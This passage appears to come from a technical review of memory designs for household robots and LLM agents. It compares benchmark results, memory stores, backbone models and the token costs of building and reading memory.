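Camera images were the best value. They cost no more to write than notes alone, because the program saves them without calling a model, and they made memory cheaper to read, although they take up more storage. With notes alone, the model used more reasoning tokens per request than with any other kind of memory, probably because it kept trying to work out things the notes didn't contain.

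The text notes were at a disadvantage because the benchmark leaves colours and textures out of them. The descriptions could include these details, but images still scored higher than the longest descriptions (73% to 55%) in tasks that depended on an object's colour or pattern. Making the descriptions 16 times longer added only 4 points overall.

Scene graphs raised success from 67% to 77% in tasks about spatial layout. They didn't help with counting objects or recognising them by appearance. CoELA's planner receives neither images nor positions, so its prompt is closest to the text notes, which helped least of the kinds of memory tested.

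Saving every image uses more and more storage, so Wang and colleagues also let the model decide which ones to keep, based on the text notes and without seeing the images. Depending on how the memory was organised, the model kept 8% to 55% of the images, and success fell by 4 to 17 points.

### When organising the notes pays off

The simplest way to organise notes is to keep a transcript, which takes no model calls to write. The other four methods in MeMoREval use a language model to maintain wiki pages, linked notes or extracted facts. The table compares the methods on 41 tasks, first with a separate history for each task and then with 10 or 11 tasks joined into one long history. All versions also had images and scene graphs.

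| Method | Separate histories | Joined histories |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 72% | 22% |
| Wiki pages | 67% | 74% |
| A-Mem | 75% | 73% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 72% |
| ObsMem | 77% | 58% |

With short histories, the transcript did as well as the average of the other four, so having a model organise the notes brought no clear benefit. With long histories, the transcript failed because the model could read only 20,000 characters of notes at a time, and the older part no longer fitted. The experimenters set this limit, and current models can read far more. With a higher limit, a robot could rely on a transcript for longer before it needed anything more elaborate.

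MeMoREval's robot also can't look again, as a real one usually can. Forgetting would therefore often slow a real robot down, as it did the agents in CoELA's ablation, rather than make it fail. Wang and colleagues' method completed two short demonstrations on a physical robot, using a map on which people had labelled the objects by hand.

### Changes, failed actions and household habits

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, let the agent see its surroundings while it acts. Each of their 2,554 simulated episodes starts with a history, typically of about 80 steps, that contains one or more important clues among unrelated activity. The agent then has up to eight actions to complete a new task. There are four kinds of task:

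- **Passive observation** (1,036 episodes): find an object that was visible earlier among many others.
- **Dynamic tracking** (1,052 episodes): act on an object's latest location or state after it has changed.
- **Interaction failure** (263 episodes): avoid a drawer or cabinet that an earlier attempt showed to be locked or unusable.
- **Experience generalisation** (203 episodes): put a new object where earlier corrections about similar objects suggest it belongs.

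To check that these tasks require memory, Liang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 mini received in 800 of the episodes. It succeeded in 36.6% of them with the full history as text, 15.2% when neutral text replaced the important clue, and 11.0% with no history. When it received only the fact it needed, it succeeded in 69.1%. Finding the right fact in a long history was therefore a major difficulty, but the model still failed almost a third of the tasks even when it received only that fact.

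Liang and colleagues also built EMem, a memory system with three stores. The spatial store holds the latest location and state of each object, the event store holds actions, their results and any corrections, and the scene store holds selected images with captions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and the average weights the four kinds of task equally.

| Backbone and memory | Average | Passive observation | Dynamic tracking | Interaction failure | Experience generalisation |
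|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, full text history | 35.3 | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TeleMem | 37.8 | 49.9 | 72.0 | 4.2 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, EMem | 58.9 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4, full text history | 56.8 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full text history | 64.2 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 |

The memory system EMem raised GPT-5.4 mini's average by almost 24 points. TeleMem was excellent at tracking changes but poor at learning from failed actions. Adding a memory module doesn't guarantee improvement, since MIRIX, MemVerse and MMA averaged between 23% and 29%, worse than the plain text history.

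Liang and colleagues then removed EMem's stores one at a time, which is the test that CoELA never had.

| Version of EMem | Average | Passive observation | Dynamic tracking | Interaction failure | Experience generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stores | 58.9 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 62.1 |
| Without the spatial store | 47.9 | 59.1 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 50.3 |
| Without the event store | 46.9 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 27.4 | 45.3 |
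| Without the scene store | 47.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 31.9 | 56.2 |

Each store added 11 or 12 points on average, but they mattered most for different tasks. Tracking changes depended most on the spatial store, and finding objects seen in passing depended most on the images. Avoiding failed actions and applying corrections depended most on the event store. This suggests that CoELA's map and action log are both useful, though the log may be too short to preserve an early failure. EMem has the same authors as the benchmark and was designed around these four kinds of task, so the stores' contributions might be less even on other tasks.

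### Retrieving images or pasting them all in

Filling the prompt with images hurt performance. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the full text history plus as many past camera images as would fit, its success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%. Input tokens rose almost fivefold, and the time per step rose from 4 to 39 seconds.

In MeMoREval, where images were the best value, the model first read the notes and then requested specific images by step number. The results are compatible if a model benefits from access to images but has trouble finding the relevant one among hundreds. Saving all the images and showing the model only a few seems better.

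EMem avoids crowding the prompt by processing the history one step at a time, but this takes one model call per step. A typical history requires about 80 calls before the task begins. A robot could spread these calls over its normal operation.

### Better memory or a stronger backbone

In EmbodiedMemory-Bench, switching from GPT-5.4 mini to the larger GPT-5.4 raised the average score by 21.5 points, nearly as much as adding EMem did. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than either without any memory system. A stronger model can therefore make up for the lack of EMem on average, but not on every kind of task. GPT-5.4 mini with EMem beat both stronger models at finding objects and tracking changes. The stronger models were better at avoiding failed actions and applying corrections, which require more reasoning. Nobody tested EMem with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash, so it's unclear how much memory would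 help a strong model on this benchmark.

MeMoREval tested different models with the same kinds of memory, organising the notes in three ways, with one run of each. The reading costs below are based on its token counts and prices for the version with images and scene graphs.

| Backbone | Text notes | Longest descriptions | Images | Images and scene graphs | Reading cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
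| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40% | 62% | 70% | 72% | $0.06 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 36% | 39% | 55% | 57% | $0.18 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 33% | 45% | 41% | 50% | $0.007 |

With text notes, the three models scored within 7 points of one another, presumably because none of them could recover information that the notes left out. With images and scene graphs, the range widened to 22 points, so a better backbone helped more when the memory held more information. GPT 5.6 Sol cost three times as much per task as Gemini 3.7 Flash but completed fewer tasks. GLM 5.3 Flash, the cheapest model, did slightly better with long descriptions than with images.

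The benefit of a ready-made memory system also varies between strong models. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's average progress score from 0.178 to 0.343 but left another model's almost unchanged (−0.001). Jayaram and colleagues found that capable models gained most from stored guidelines on tasks of medium difficulty. They expect memory to help a model with tasks it narrowly fails, but not with tasks far beyond its ability. As models improve, however, memory can help with harder tasks. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, guidelines raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the most difficult tier from 73.3% to 83.1%.

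Switching the language model can also change how well an existing memory store works. *Memory Tax* (2026) kept each store fixed and changed only the model that answered questions from it. Scores varied more across models for many memory systems than for a simple search of the original history, so developers who plan to upgrade the model later have a good reason to keep the original records.

### The cost of building a store

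*FlexA-Mem* (2026) counts all tokens each method uses per task, including those used to build the memory. Every method except full history had a memory budget of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. In SWE-bench, agents fix bugs in real software.

| Method | AppWorld | SWE-bench | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 134,000 | 210,000 | 105,000 |
| Search for relevant pieces | 193,000 | 522,000 | 8,000 |
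| FlexA-Mem | 151,000 | 344,000 | 177,000 |
| A-Mem | 567,000 | 1,148,000 | 1,050,000 |

A-Mem, which has a model write and link notes, used four to ten times as many tokens as giving the model the full history. Searching the original text used over 90% fewer tokens than the full history on LongMemEval, where the model only answers a question. On the two agent benchmarks, searching used more tokens than the full history, perhaps because agents with incomplete information took more steps.

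A stronger backbone model makes an expensive memory store harder to justify. In a conversational test in *MemoryTax* (2026), Mem0 did better than the full transcript with GPT-4o mini, worse with GPT-6 Luna and equally well with Claude Opus 5.5. With all three models, building the store alone cost more than the entire full-transcript run.

The number of tokens needed to build a memory can also grow faster than the history it records. *Agent Memory* (2026) measured this in systems that consult their existing entries before merging or rewriting them, where each addition takes more tokens to process as the store grows. Searching the original text by keyword or similarity adds almost no language-model computation, however much text there is.

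For a household robot, the useful records that take the least computation are therefore those that ordinary software can write: the map, the progress count, the action log and the saved camera images. Notes written by a model take more computation, so they are worth making only if the robot uses them repeatedly. A record of where a household keeps things could be used often enough within a day, but a summary of one ten-minute search for a lighter might never be useful again.
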